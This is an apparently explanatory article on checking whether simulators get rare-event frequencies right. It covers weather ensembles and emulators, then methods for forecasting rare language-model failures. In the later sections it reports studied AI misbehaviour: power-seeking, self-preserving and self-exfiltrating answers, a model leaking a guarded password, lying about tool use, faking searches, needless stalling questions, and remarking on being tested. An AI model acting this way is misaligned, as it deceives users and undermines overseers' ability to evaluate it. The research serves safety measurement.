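The simulator's score and the real score can measure different things even when they have the same name. For example, a month's average temperature is a poor guide to its hottest afternoon. A developer who scores a language model's responses by length will find runaway generation but miss short, dangerous answers.

Even careful measurements of the same quantity can disagree in the tail. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) counted how often temperatures and winds over land in 2022 broke the local 1979–2021 record for the same calendar month. The historical records came from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a weather model. The 2022 values came from either ERA5 or the starting fields of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) high-resolution forecasts, another estimate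 of the same weather.

| Records broken in 2022 | According to ERA5 | According to ECMWF's starting fields |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 5,129 | 3,514 |
| Cold | 1,665 | 2,275 |
| Wind | 2,971 | 5,838 |

Each case counted is one grid cell at one time. Part of the difference arises because the second source's climate differs slightly from that of the source used to set the records. An analyst who took one source as the simulator and the other as reality would conclude that the simulator's rate of record winds was wrong by a factor of two. Van Velthoven and colleagues recommend station measurements as an independent check, and note that their own data, two readings a day on a 1.5-degree grid, can't capture gusts or local peaks.

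### Learned simulators that pull extremes back

A simulator that learns from data can also learn to predict averages. Developers often train weather models to minimise squared error, and the forecast that minimises it is the average of the possible outcomes. If the temperature in five days is equally likely to be 30 or 40 degrees, the best forecast by this standard is 35, although neither outcome is 35.

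Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, looked for this effect in ten AI weather models. They chose two heatwaves and two cold outbreaks, and selected the grid points where the real temperature was more than two standard deviations beyond the local average. They then plotted the forecast error against δ, the size of the extreme in standard deviations. Their theory predicts

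bias ≈ −α · δ

where α is the attenuation, the share of each further standard deviation that the forecast misses. In five-day forecasts, α went up to about 0.28 for heat and from 0.34 to 0.56 for cold. The forecasts of AIFS, a model from ECMWF, had almost no attenuation in heat but an α of about 0.44 in both cold outbreaks. For each further standard deviation of cold, they fell short by another 0.44.

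Garg and colleagues regard this as evidence that models trained on past data fail beyond the range of that data. An earlier global study of record-breaking weather reached a similar conclusion about three AI models. But Van Velthoven and colleagues show that the pattern can arise even in an ideal average forecast, because the analyst selected cases that turned out to be extreme.

A normal distribution makes the effect easy to calculate. Let the real outcomes have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let r² be the share of their variance that is predictable five days ahead. An ideal forecast equals the real outcome on average, whatever value it takes. But if the analyst selects cases by the real outcome x, the average forecast in those cases is r² · x, so the shortfall is

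x − r² · x = (1 − r²) · x

If r² is 0.56, even a forecast that can't be improved on average has a slope of 0.44, the same as AIFS's in the cold outbreaks. So the slope alone can't show that a model fails to extrapolate. Some models attenuated heat far more than AIFS did, which suggests that model quality also matters.

The slope is also the wrong measure for an analyst who wants tail quantiles. A model that generates single possible outcomes, each drawn from the correct distribution given the information available five days ahead, would have the same slope of 0.44. Its outcomes would nevertheless have exactly the right tail when pooled over many days. Average forecasts would not. With r² at 0.56, their standard deviation is about 0.75 instead of 1, and the loss gets worse along the tail:

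| Real frequency of the event | Frequency in ideal average forecasts | Factor by which it is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 23 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,100 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 55,000 | 55 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3 million | 300 |

Every level in this example is about 25% too low. Because the error is proportional, it leaves the ratio of the spacings unchanged, so the analyst could not detect it from the implied ξ. A simulator that supplies a prior therefore needs to generate individual outcomes rather than averages.

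### Tail frequencies in weather ensembles

An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same day, each representing one possible outcome. Two studies from October 2026 compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physical one, which solves equations of atmospheric motion. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined heat over land in 2022. It set thresholds at each grid cell from the 1979 to 2017 climate and compared the number of exceedances each ensemble predicted with the number that occurred.

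Three days ahead, the physical ensemble predicted 0.88 exceedances of the 90% quantile for every one that occurred. For record-breaking heat, the figure fell to 0.68. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the ensemble. The two AI ensembles did much better, predicting 1.03 to 1.06 exceedances for every one that occurred. A model that learns from past data can evidently still give record heat about the right probability.

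Wessel and colleagues also tested a standard statistical correction, which replaces the physical ensemble with a normal distribution with an adjusted mean and spread. The corrected forecasts seemed well calibrated overall, but they predicted 1.12 exceedances of the 90% quantile for each real one and 1.39 records for each real record. The correction fixed the bulk of the distribution but turned the ensemble's underestimate of the tail into an overestimate.

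Van Velthoven and colleagues looked at heat more than two standard deviations above the previous record. Two days ahead, the physical ensemble predicted 8.3 such cases for each one that occurred. Two AI ensembles predicted more than twice as many cases as occurred, and two others predicted only about two thirds as many. These ratios are very uncertain because there were only 28 real cases, and some may have come from the same heatwave.

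Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the physical ensemble predicted too much extreme heat, while Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted too little. The two studies used different thresholds, forecast times and estimates of the real weather. Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against ECMWF's starting fields. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, and they suspect that defining the records by ERA5 puts the physical ensemble at a disadvantage, because the ensemble's climate differs slightly from ERA5's. The sign of a simulator's tail error can apparently depend on which data it is checked against.

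Van Velthoven and colleagues also scored the ensembles on how accurate their probabilities were for values beyond a record. All four AI ensembles beat the physical ensemble on heat, even those that predicted more than twice as many extreme cases as occurred. For one of them, about 99% of the improvement at the record level came from cases in which no record was broken. Avoiding false alarms is valuable in a forecast, but it doesn't establish that the forecast predicts the right frequency of extremes, which a prior depends on.

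### Emulators that match the bulk better than the tail

An emulator is a fast model trained to imitate a slower simulator. It adds a second source of error, because the emulator's tail can differ from the simulator's, which can itself differ from reality. Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari (2025) built emulators of three climate models in *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs*. Each emulator generates monthly maps of temperature, rainfall, humidity and wind. They measured overall agreement with the earth mover distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

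The match was good in most regions as measured by the earth mover distance. But Bouabid and colleagues warn that this distance is insensitive to the far tail. For example, if 1 in 100,000 outcomes is 1,000 units too low, the distance increases by only 0.01 units. They therefore compared tail quantiles directly, from 99% to 99.999%, in an emissions scenario they had kept out of training.

The emulated quantiles were mostly within 10% of the climate model's. The errors were larger at rarer levels, which Bouabid and colleagues attribute to there being fewer training examples. The emulator did worst on rainfall, where the 99% quantile was too low in several regions and quantiles above that were much too high in many regions. Most of the errors were too large to be due to chance.

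A 10% error in estimating a level can cause a large error in estimating how often outcomes exceed it. If a quantity is normally distributed around zero and the estimate of its 99.999% quantile is 10% too low, real outcomes will exceed that estimate about six times as often as intended. Monthly averages also make extremes easier to emulate, because averaging moves them closer to the bulk of the distribution. Bouabid and colleagues expect daily or hourly extremes to be harder.

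The fluid study by Thiel and colleagues has the clearest contrast between bulk and tail. They trained a neural network to correct the coarse simulation so that its long-run statistics would match those of the fine simulation. They measured the KL divergence between the two distributions and the error in how often any part of the flow exceeded a high threshold. The last column is the average absolute error in these probabilities over three thresholds and both layers of the flow.

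| Network | Length of training data | KL divergence | Error in event frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 0.071 | 0.121 |
| Standard | 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.117 |
| With instability signal | 50 | 0.036 | 0.072 |

Twenty times as much training data reduced the divergence by a factor of 18 but hardly changed the error in event frequency. In the third row, Thiel and colleagues also gave the network information from small, deliberately disturbed copies of the coarse simulation, whose spread indicates when the flow is becoming unstable. This network's divergence was nine times that of the standard network trained on the long dataset, but its error in event frequency was almost 40% smaller. A developer choosing between them by overall fit would have picked the one that was worse on extremes.

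Longer training brought some improvement that the average doesn't show. It reduced the frequency error in the lower layer, where the events originate, from 0.147 to 0.106, so given the average, the error in the upper layer must have risen. Other measures of the tail also improved. An error of 0.12 in a probability is only possible for fairly common events, so the experiment doesn't establish what happens for events with a probability of 1 in a million.

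### What direct checks can detect

A developer can check the simulated rate against real trials, but may need a very large number of them. Suppose the simulated rate is 1 in a million and the real rate is ten times higher, at 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 3/0.00001 = 300,000 real trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident. With 10,000 trials, the chance is less than 10%.

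One incident in 300,000 trials would be weak evidence against the simulator, because at least one would occur 26% of the time if the simulated rate were correct. A stronger test uses about 630,000 trials and rejects the simulated rate if three or more incidents occur. It detects the tenfold error 95% of the time and wrongly rejects a correct simulator 2.6% of the time.

### Fidelity tests for large weather ensembles

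Climate researchers also have few real extremes to study, and they have developed a routine for deciding when to trust an ensemble. In the UNSEEN method (UNprecedented Simulated Extremes using ENsembles), they treat the members of a forecast ensemble as alternative versions of recent years. Forty real years with 50 members each give 2,000 simulated years, which an analyst can use to estimate how likely events are when the real record is too short to contain them.

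Before using the ensemble, researchers test its stability and fidelity, as Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part II*, describe in a brief summary of the method. An ensemble is stable if its distribution doesn't drift as the forecasts run further ahead. Fidelity means that the simulated distribution is consistent with the observed one. A common fidelity test has three steps:

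1. Draw thousands of samples from the simulated years, each as long as the real record.
2. Calculate the mean, standard deviation, skewness (a measure of asymmetry) and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of every sample.
3. Check whether the real record's four values fall within the middle 95% of the simulated ones.

A pass means the real record could plausibly have come from the simulator, which is useful evidence against large errors in the bulk. With 40 years of normally distributed data, for example, the test would detect an offset of half a standard deviation almost 90% of the time. It is much less likely to detect errors in the tail, because the kurtosis of 40 values depends mostly on the largest few and varies widely from sample to sample. A shorter record widens all four ranges, so the simulator passes more easily when there is less evidence about it.

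Suppose the simulator lacks a type of storm that occurs once in 500 years. A 40-year record has a 92% chance of containing no such storm, and in that case the simulator is as likely to pass a check against the record as a perfect one. If every such storm exceeds the simulated 10,000-year level, the real return period of that level is about 480 years.

A short record can also make a correct simulator look wrong. Liu and colleagues note that the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave broke previous records by up to 5°C and exceeded upper limits that statisticians had estimated from limited data. A simulator that generated such heat in 2020 would have seemed unrealistic compared with those limits.

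A very large ensemble reaches further into the tail than validation tests run on a small one. Mahesh and colleagues used an AI model to generate 7,424 forecasts from each day of the summer of 2023. They chose that number because it takes about 7,000 draws from a normal distribution to reach four standard deviations from the mean. They had previously tested the system with 58 members and found it comparable to ECMWF's ensemble on several measures, including one for extremes. But 58 draws from a normal distribution typically reach only about 2.6 standard deviations. They describe these validation results as prerequisites for running a huge ensemble. They focus on forecasts ten days ahead, partly because they can still compare these with the weather that followed.

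Liu and colleagues avoid the limits of a short observational record by testing their method on 1,000 years of climate model output. This output contains far more extremes than any set of observations, so it can show what a neural network loses when it learns from a short sample, but not errors in the climate model's own tail.

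## Forecasting rare language-model failures from the tail of a test set

If a test of a language model produces no harmful answers, counting failures gives only the rule-of-three bound. But a query that got a safe answer in the test might get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt, and the probability of a harmful answer varies enormously between queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues learn more from the same test by fitting a tail model to the highest of these probabilities and extrapolating to the scale of deployment.

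The test set here serves as the simulator, often literally, because another language model writes the queries. The tail model also fixes the shape parameter ξ in advance, which amounts to a very strong prior on the shape. The method therefore shows how such a prior can help a forecast and also hide problems with it.

### How the forecast works

A query's elicitation probability, p, is the probability that the model's answer to it shows a stated unwanted behaviour. The forecast takes five steps, with natural logarithms throughout:

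1. Draw m test queries and measure p for each. The analyst can sample many answers per query and count the bad ones, or calculate the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Sort the scores. Estimate the share of all queries that score above the i-th highest as i/(m + 1).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share, S, by least squares: log S(ψ) = aψ + b.
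5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score that one query in n exceeds by setting log S to −log n. This gives ψ_n = −(log n + b)/a, and converting back gives p_n = exp(−e^(−ψ_n)).

(The original paper prints log n − b in the last step, which doesn't follow from the fitted line and looks like a sign error.)

In the tests, the highest elicitation probabilities ranged from about 10^−40 to nearly 1. The two logarithms map probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so extending the straight line never gives a probability above 1.

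Jones and colleagues use the extended line to forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk, which they forecast as p_n, is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 0.5. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of the n queries once.

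### An example with round numbers

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth highest elicitation probability is 1 in 100 million and the highest is 1 in 10,000, with the other eight close to a straight line between them. The fit gives a = −3.32 and b = −14.28, and the forecasts follow:

| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability | Score ψ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^−8 | −2.91 | Test |
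| 1 in 1,000 | 10^−4 | −2.22 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^−2 | −1.53 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^−1 | −0.83 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10^−0.5, or 0.32 | −0.14 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.69 to the score, which halves the exponent of the probability. If the model answered each test query once, the chance of any harmful answer would be about 1 in 9,000. But the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that produces a harmful answer a tenth of the time, and it puts the aggregate risk at a little over 40%.

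### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test concerned instructions for making or handling ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each, a language model wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the information. Jones and colleagues divided these queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They calculated elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, and compared each forecast with the actual value in the deployment set.

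For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test-set scores, which extrapolates from average queries instead of the most dangerous ones. They call this the log-normal method because it makes −log p log-normal. The table gives the average absolute error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
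| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually fairly accurate but occasionally useless, and a developer can't tell from the forecast which case applies.

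The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal method barely improved. Anthropic's summary of *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* gives a higher success rate, with 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten.

Underestimates matter most for safety. The straight line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%. Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method would do so half the time, so the straight line errs towards caution. It is more cautious than that comparison suggests. The method forecasts the level that one query in n exceeds, and the worst of n queries lies above that level with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%, so even an exactly correct forecast of the level would underestimate the worst query that often.

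Most of these tests measured harm by p, the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, but a model can give the same information in many other words. The researchers checked this with a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and looked for a keyword. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test. This task was easier because the deployment sets had at most 10,000 queries and the probabilities were large enough to measure by sampling. More efficient estimators of output probabilities could extend such checks to rarer answers, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes.

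Jones and colleagues also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the log-normal method. The gap was narrower, at 0.14 against 0.18, in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one.

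Anthropic released all of these models in 2024 and has since replaced them several times, so the error rates may not carry over to current models. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of a fixed answer then depends on the reasoning before it, so it can no longer be computed in a single pass.

The largest deployment sets were also much smaller than commercial deployments. The aggregate-risk forecasts went up to 500,000 queries, drawn repeatedly from the same 100,000. The researchers argue that reaching billions of queries would require only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. In the worked example, going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six tenfold steps instead of two, and the forecast error caused by a wrong slope grows in proportion to the number of steps.

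### One distribution for test and deployment

In all of these tests, the test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, so the forecasts were tested against a change in the number of queries but not in what people ask. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small beta test. They also note that attackers adapt to the model they are attacking, and that users put more capable models to new uses.

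*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* has the same limitation. It used 30% of its reworded queries to reliably predict worst-query risk in the remaining 70%, but the queries were rewordings of 309 questions, and rewordings of the same question could appear in both groups.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, measured how forecast error changes when test and deployment prompts come from different distributions. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, a password and told the model never to reveal it, then scored each prompt by the probability that the model's next word was the password. When the test and deployment prompts came from the same mixture, the forecast's squared error averaged 3.08, or about 1.8 orders of magnitude. When the test set contained only the mildest family of prompts and the deployment set contained the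 others, the average squared error rose to 13.83, or about 3.7 orders of magnitude.

They also prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence and still have very different worst scores if the deployment is large enough.

### The straight line as a prior on ξ

If log S(ψ) is a straight line, aψ + b, then S(ψ) = e^b · e^(aψ), which is an exponential tail. This is a GPD tail with ξ = 0 and scale σ = −1/a. The method in effect uses a prior that puts all its probability on ξ = 0 for the transformed score, and no amount of test data can shift that prior.

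Jones and colleagues offer some justification for assuming a tail of this kind, known as the Gumbel type, which many distributions have. They expect this type in particular by analogy with training, where a model's average loss tends to fall as a power of the amount of computation. The loss is a negative log-probability, and picking the worst query from a larger set resembles searching longer for a high probability. They also plotted the measured quantiles, and many, though not all, lay close to a straight line.

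Ten scores are too few to determine the tail's shape parameter, ξ. If ξ is zero, the large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.32 for an estimate from ten excesses, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.6. Fixing ξ removes this uncertainty from the calculation, which probably explains much of the method's stability. But the forecast is sensitive to the tail's shape, and the real shape may differ from the one assumed.

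In the worked example, keep the two measured levels and let ξ vary. By the spacing rule for GPD quantiles, each further step in the score is 10^ξ times the one before, which gives these forecasts of worst-query risk:

| ξ of the score | 100,000 queries | 1,000,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| −0.1 | 0.032 | 0.089 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.97 |

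With ξ at −0.2, the score has an upper limit, and no query would produce a harmful answer more than about 6% of the time. With ξ at 0.2, a deployment of a million queries would include one that almost always produces a harmful answer.

An analyst could replace the fixed value of ξ with a prior built from quantiles. No published study appears to have done this for elicitation probabilities, so this procedure is inferred from the methods already described. The analyst would score a large set of generated queries on earlier models, find the scores that 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 queries exceed, and calculate ξ from their spacing. The Anthropic data, with 19 substances and four models, could supply up to 76 estimates of ξ. After allowing for sampling error, the analyst would use the remaining variation between cases to set the prior's width.

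Suppose the estimates centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. An estimate of the shape from ten new scores would have a standard error of 0.32, too large to narrow this prior much. The central forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 0.10, with a 95% range of about 0.01 to 0.6 from uncertainty about the shape alone. The average forecast would rise to about 0.15, because a heavier tail raises the probability by more than a lighter one lowers it. The main gain would be the interval, which the original method lacks and Jones and colleagues list as future work. If the estimates centred on another value, the central forecast would also change.

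### Where the forecast error comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum break the error into parts that a prior on ξ can and can't address. Let q(y) be the score that one query in e^y exceeds, and let q′ be the slope of that curve at the depth of the highest test score. For an exponential tail, q′ is just the scale σ. The error in forecasting the highest deployment score is then

forecast − actual = T + C − G + remainder

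Here T is the rank term, C the curvature term and G the occupancy term.

The rank term is noise from having only ten points. Measured in units of q′, its distribution is the same for every model and depends only on the number of points, the ratio of deployment queries to test queries, and the shares the analyst assigns to the ranked scores. With the shares i/(m + 1), it has an upward bias. The highest of m test scores is rarer than its assigned share suggests, by a factor of about e^0.58 when averaged on a log scale, while the tenth highest is nearly in the right place. The scores therefore seem to climb faster than they do, so the extended line ends up too high. This bias probably explains much of the overestimation in the Anthropic results.

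For a fit to ten points from an exactly exponential tail, an earlier version of the paper reports that the forecast exceeds the true 1-in-n score by an average of 1.4 scale units when deployment is ten times the size of the test, and 2.1 units when it is 100 times the size. In the worked example, where the scale is 0.30, the 2.1-unit bias would make the forecast score 0.63 too high on average, enough to turn a true probability of 0.10 into a forecast of about 0.29. A different choice of shares can remove the bias but not the random variation. Even an efficient fit to ten scores estimates the scale with a standard error of about 32%, and an error of that size in either direction would by itself move the forecast to roughly 0.01 or 0.3.

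The curvature term arises when the tail isn't exponential. The forecast is too high if the tail is lighter, because scores climb more slowly than the line, and too low if it is heavier. For a GPD, the relative curvature q″/q′ is exactly ξ, so this term is the error from fixing ξ at zero when it has another value. Schwarzer and Niekum's approximation works when the relative curvature shrinks towards zero far out in the tail, but it does not work for tails that follow a power law or have an upper limit, where the remainder can be as large as the rank term.

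### Rare kinds of query missing from the test

The occupancy term is the most worrying for safety because it can only make the forecast too low. It appears when deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of query that the test set lacks. The ten highest test scores then all come from ordinary queries, and the line describes only those queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum built a case of this kind with an agent that must cross a small grid to reach a goal. About 1.5 in 1,000 layouts are full of traps and the rest have none. A test set of 96 layouts contains 0.15 trap layouts on average, and a deployment set of 1,920 contains about three. If ε is the share of rare layouts, the probability that the test set has none and the deployment set has at least one is

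(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

which comes to about 82%. In most trials, then, the forecast has no information about the layouts that cause the worst failures.

The same thing can happen in the worked example if we include another kind of query, which makes up 1 in 5,000 queries and produces a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none of these, in which case the forecast is unchanged. But a deployment of 100,000 queries includes about 20 of them, which raises the expected number of harmful answers from about 0.6 to more than 10.

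Catching one of these queries in the test set doesn't necessarily fix the forecast. If exactly one such query's score replaces the highest of the ten, it tilts the line so much that the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries jumps from 0.10 to more than 0.999, although the true figure is now 0.5. A forecast from the other nine scores would be too low. The developer would at least have seen the dangerous query.

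A flexible tail model can't solve this, because the scores of ordinary queries may contain no information about the rare kind. A prior on ξ has the same weakness unless the cases used to set it included similar surprises. If they did, the prior would be wider or put more weight on heavier tails. That might prevent overconfidence, but it wouldn't identify the missing kind of query. A simulator would help more directly if it produced the rare queries in roughly the right proportion, but the developer would already have to know about those queries to arrange that.

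### Tails in real user prompts

Real prompts show how much the shape can vary. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one trial with Qwen3-0.6B, which they picked to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the worst of 2,050 others.

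The earlier version of their paper contains a different experiment, with the same small model, 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts. Forecasts were too high by about 1.9 times the local slope q′ for reply length and 2.5 times for rated toxicity. For a score based on offensive first words, the average error was close to zero. For the total log-loss of a reply (roughly, how improbable the model found its own text), the forecast was too low by 0.7 times the slope. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that the overestimates come from upper limits on the scores. A toxicity rating can't exceed its maximum, but a straight-line forecast can.

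An upper limit on the severity score corresponds to a negative ξ, and a forecast that is too low can reflect a positive ξ or a rare kind of prompt. A single value of ξ is therefore unlikely to suit all severity scores. To build a prior from earlier cases, an analyst would need cases that use the same score and preferably similar prompts.

### Training a model to suit the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model rather than the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks at random into a small test part and a large deployment part, forecast the model's failures in the deployment part from its scores on the test part, and fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast error. In effect, they train the model until its scores follow the straight line that the method assumes.

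Such training could increase failures, because failing more often can also make them more predictable. Training without a safeguard, and always with the same split, cut the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of revealing the password from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main method therefore ignores any adjustment to a score that would make it riskier, and a further penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on other tasks.

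In the password game, the training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, reducing the typical error from 1.8 orders of magnitude to about 0.2. Ordinary safety training and a correction applied to the forecasts afterwards each cut the squared error by less than a factor of six. The advantage was less clear on the grid, where the training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for training the agent to perform better. Adding a correction raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively.

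A version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by a little less than half. The forecast improved in 33 of 40 sets of new prompts. Earlier attempts on these prompts with the main method had badly degraded the models' replies, which the researchers attribute to applying the penalty at the wrong point in the output.

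After a model is trained against a score, the score may also stop measuring the danger. Schwarzer and Niekum scored only the first word of each reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. When they checked 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model, the original model had revealed the password in 388 and the trained one in none.

The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and most of their tasks were artificial. The method needs scores on training sets as large as the simulated deployment, so it is most useful to a developer who will make many later forecasts from small tests. They checked the result only on new tasks of kinds that had appeared in training. If the training sets lack a dangerous kind of query, the forecast could still be far too low.

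## Simulated deployments of language models compared with observed rates

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on held-out queries from the same source as the test set. OpenAI ran a harder test, comparing rates of misbehaviour in simulated ChatGPT conversations with the rates it measured after release. Williams and colleagues call this method deployment simulation, and their results are probably the best public evidence of how wrong a simulator of language-model behaviour can be.

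### How the simulation works

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Discard the current model's reply and let the unreleased model write a new one.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for every tracked category and have GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, grade the new replies. The share that it flags is the forecast.
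5. After release, apply the same graders to live conversations with the new model.

The simulation stops after one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, with users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The researchers excluded business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files, so the results don't cover those uses.

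Using the same graders before and after release makes the two rates comparable but hides some errors. If a grader misses half the lies about tools in both sets of conversations, the forecast can match the graded rate after release even though both are half the true rate. The results therefore measure how well the simulation predicts graded rates.

### Predictions made without sight of the outcomes

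The main test used GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live rates. Because the new forecasts came after the release, they could not have informed the decision to release the model.

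The abstract also mentions retrospective analyses of three earlier releases. The pooled results cover 60 forecasts, 20 each for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The conversations for the first set came from GPT-5. Retrospective forecasts are weaker evidence because the researchers could have known the outcomes while developing the method.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all these forecasts. For a live rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. The paper also reports that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The table gives eight of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, with all rates per 100,000 replies.

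| Category | Forecast | Live rate, GPT-5.4 | Live rate, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Confirmation hacking | 22.6 | 17.6 | 45.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Stating that it is in a test | 2.7 | 2.2 | 10.3 |

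Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have run a search. Confirmation hacking means asking needless questions instead of doing the task.

### The previous model's rate is hard to beat

The last column serves as a simple forecast that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this forecast, but the data did not support it. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, though its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score was the negative log-likelihood, which is higher, and so worse, when a forecast gave the observed number of cases a lower probability.

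Error factors calculated from the published rates lead to a similar conclusion. The median error factor for GPT-5.4 was 1.47 for the simulation and 1.53 for the previous rate. The simulation's worst error was a factor of 21, and the previous rate's was a factor of 5.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and live rates over the 60 forecasts. Much of this correlation arises because some categories are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

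The simulation did better when behaviour changed. Lying about tools more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. The simulation was more accurate than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The result for the 11 categories favours the simulation, because the previous rate is by definition wrong by at least that factor in each of them. A developer also doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

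OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of challenging prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on 27 predictions of whether a rate would rise or fall, covering nine categories of harmful content over three releases. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were for extremism, where no model had failed a single prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

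For GPT-5.4, the simulation also predicted the actual rates better than the challenging prompts did in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they found and corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the simulation had predicted better in eight of the nine.

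### The lowest rate with a measured accuracy

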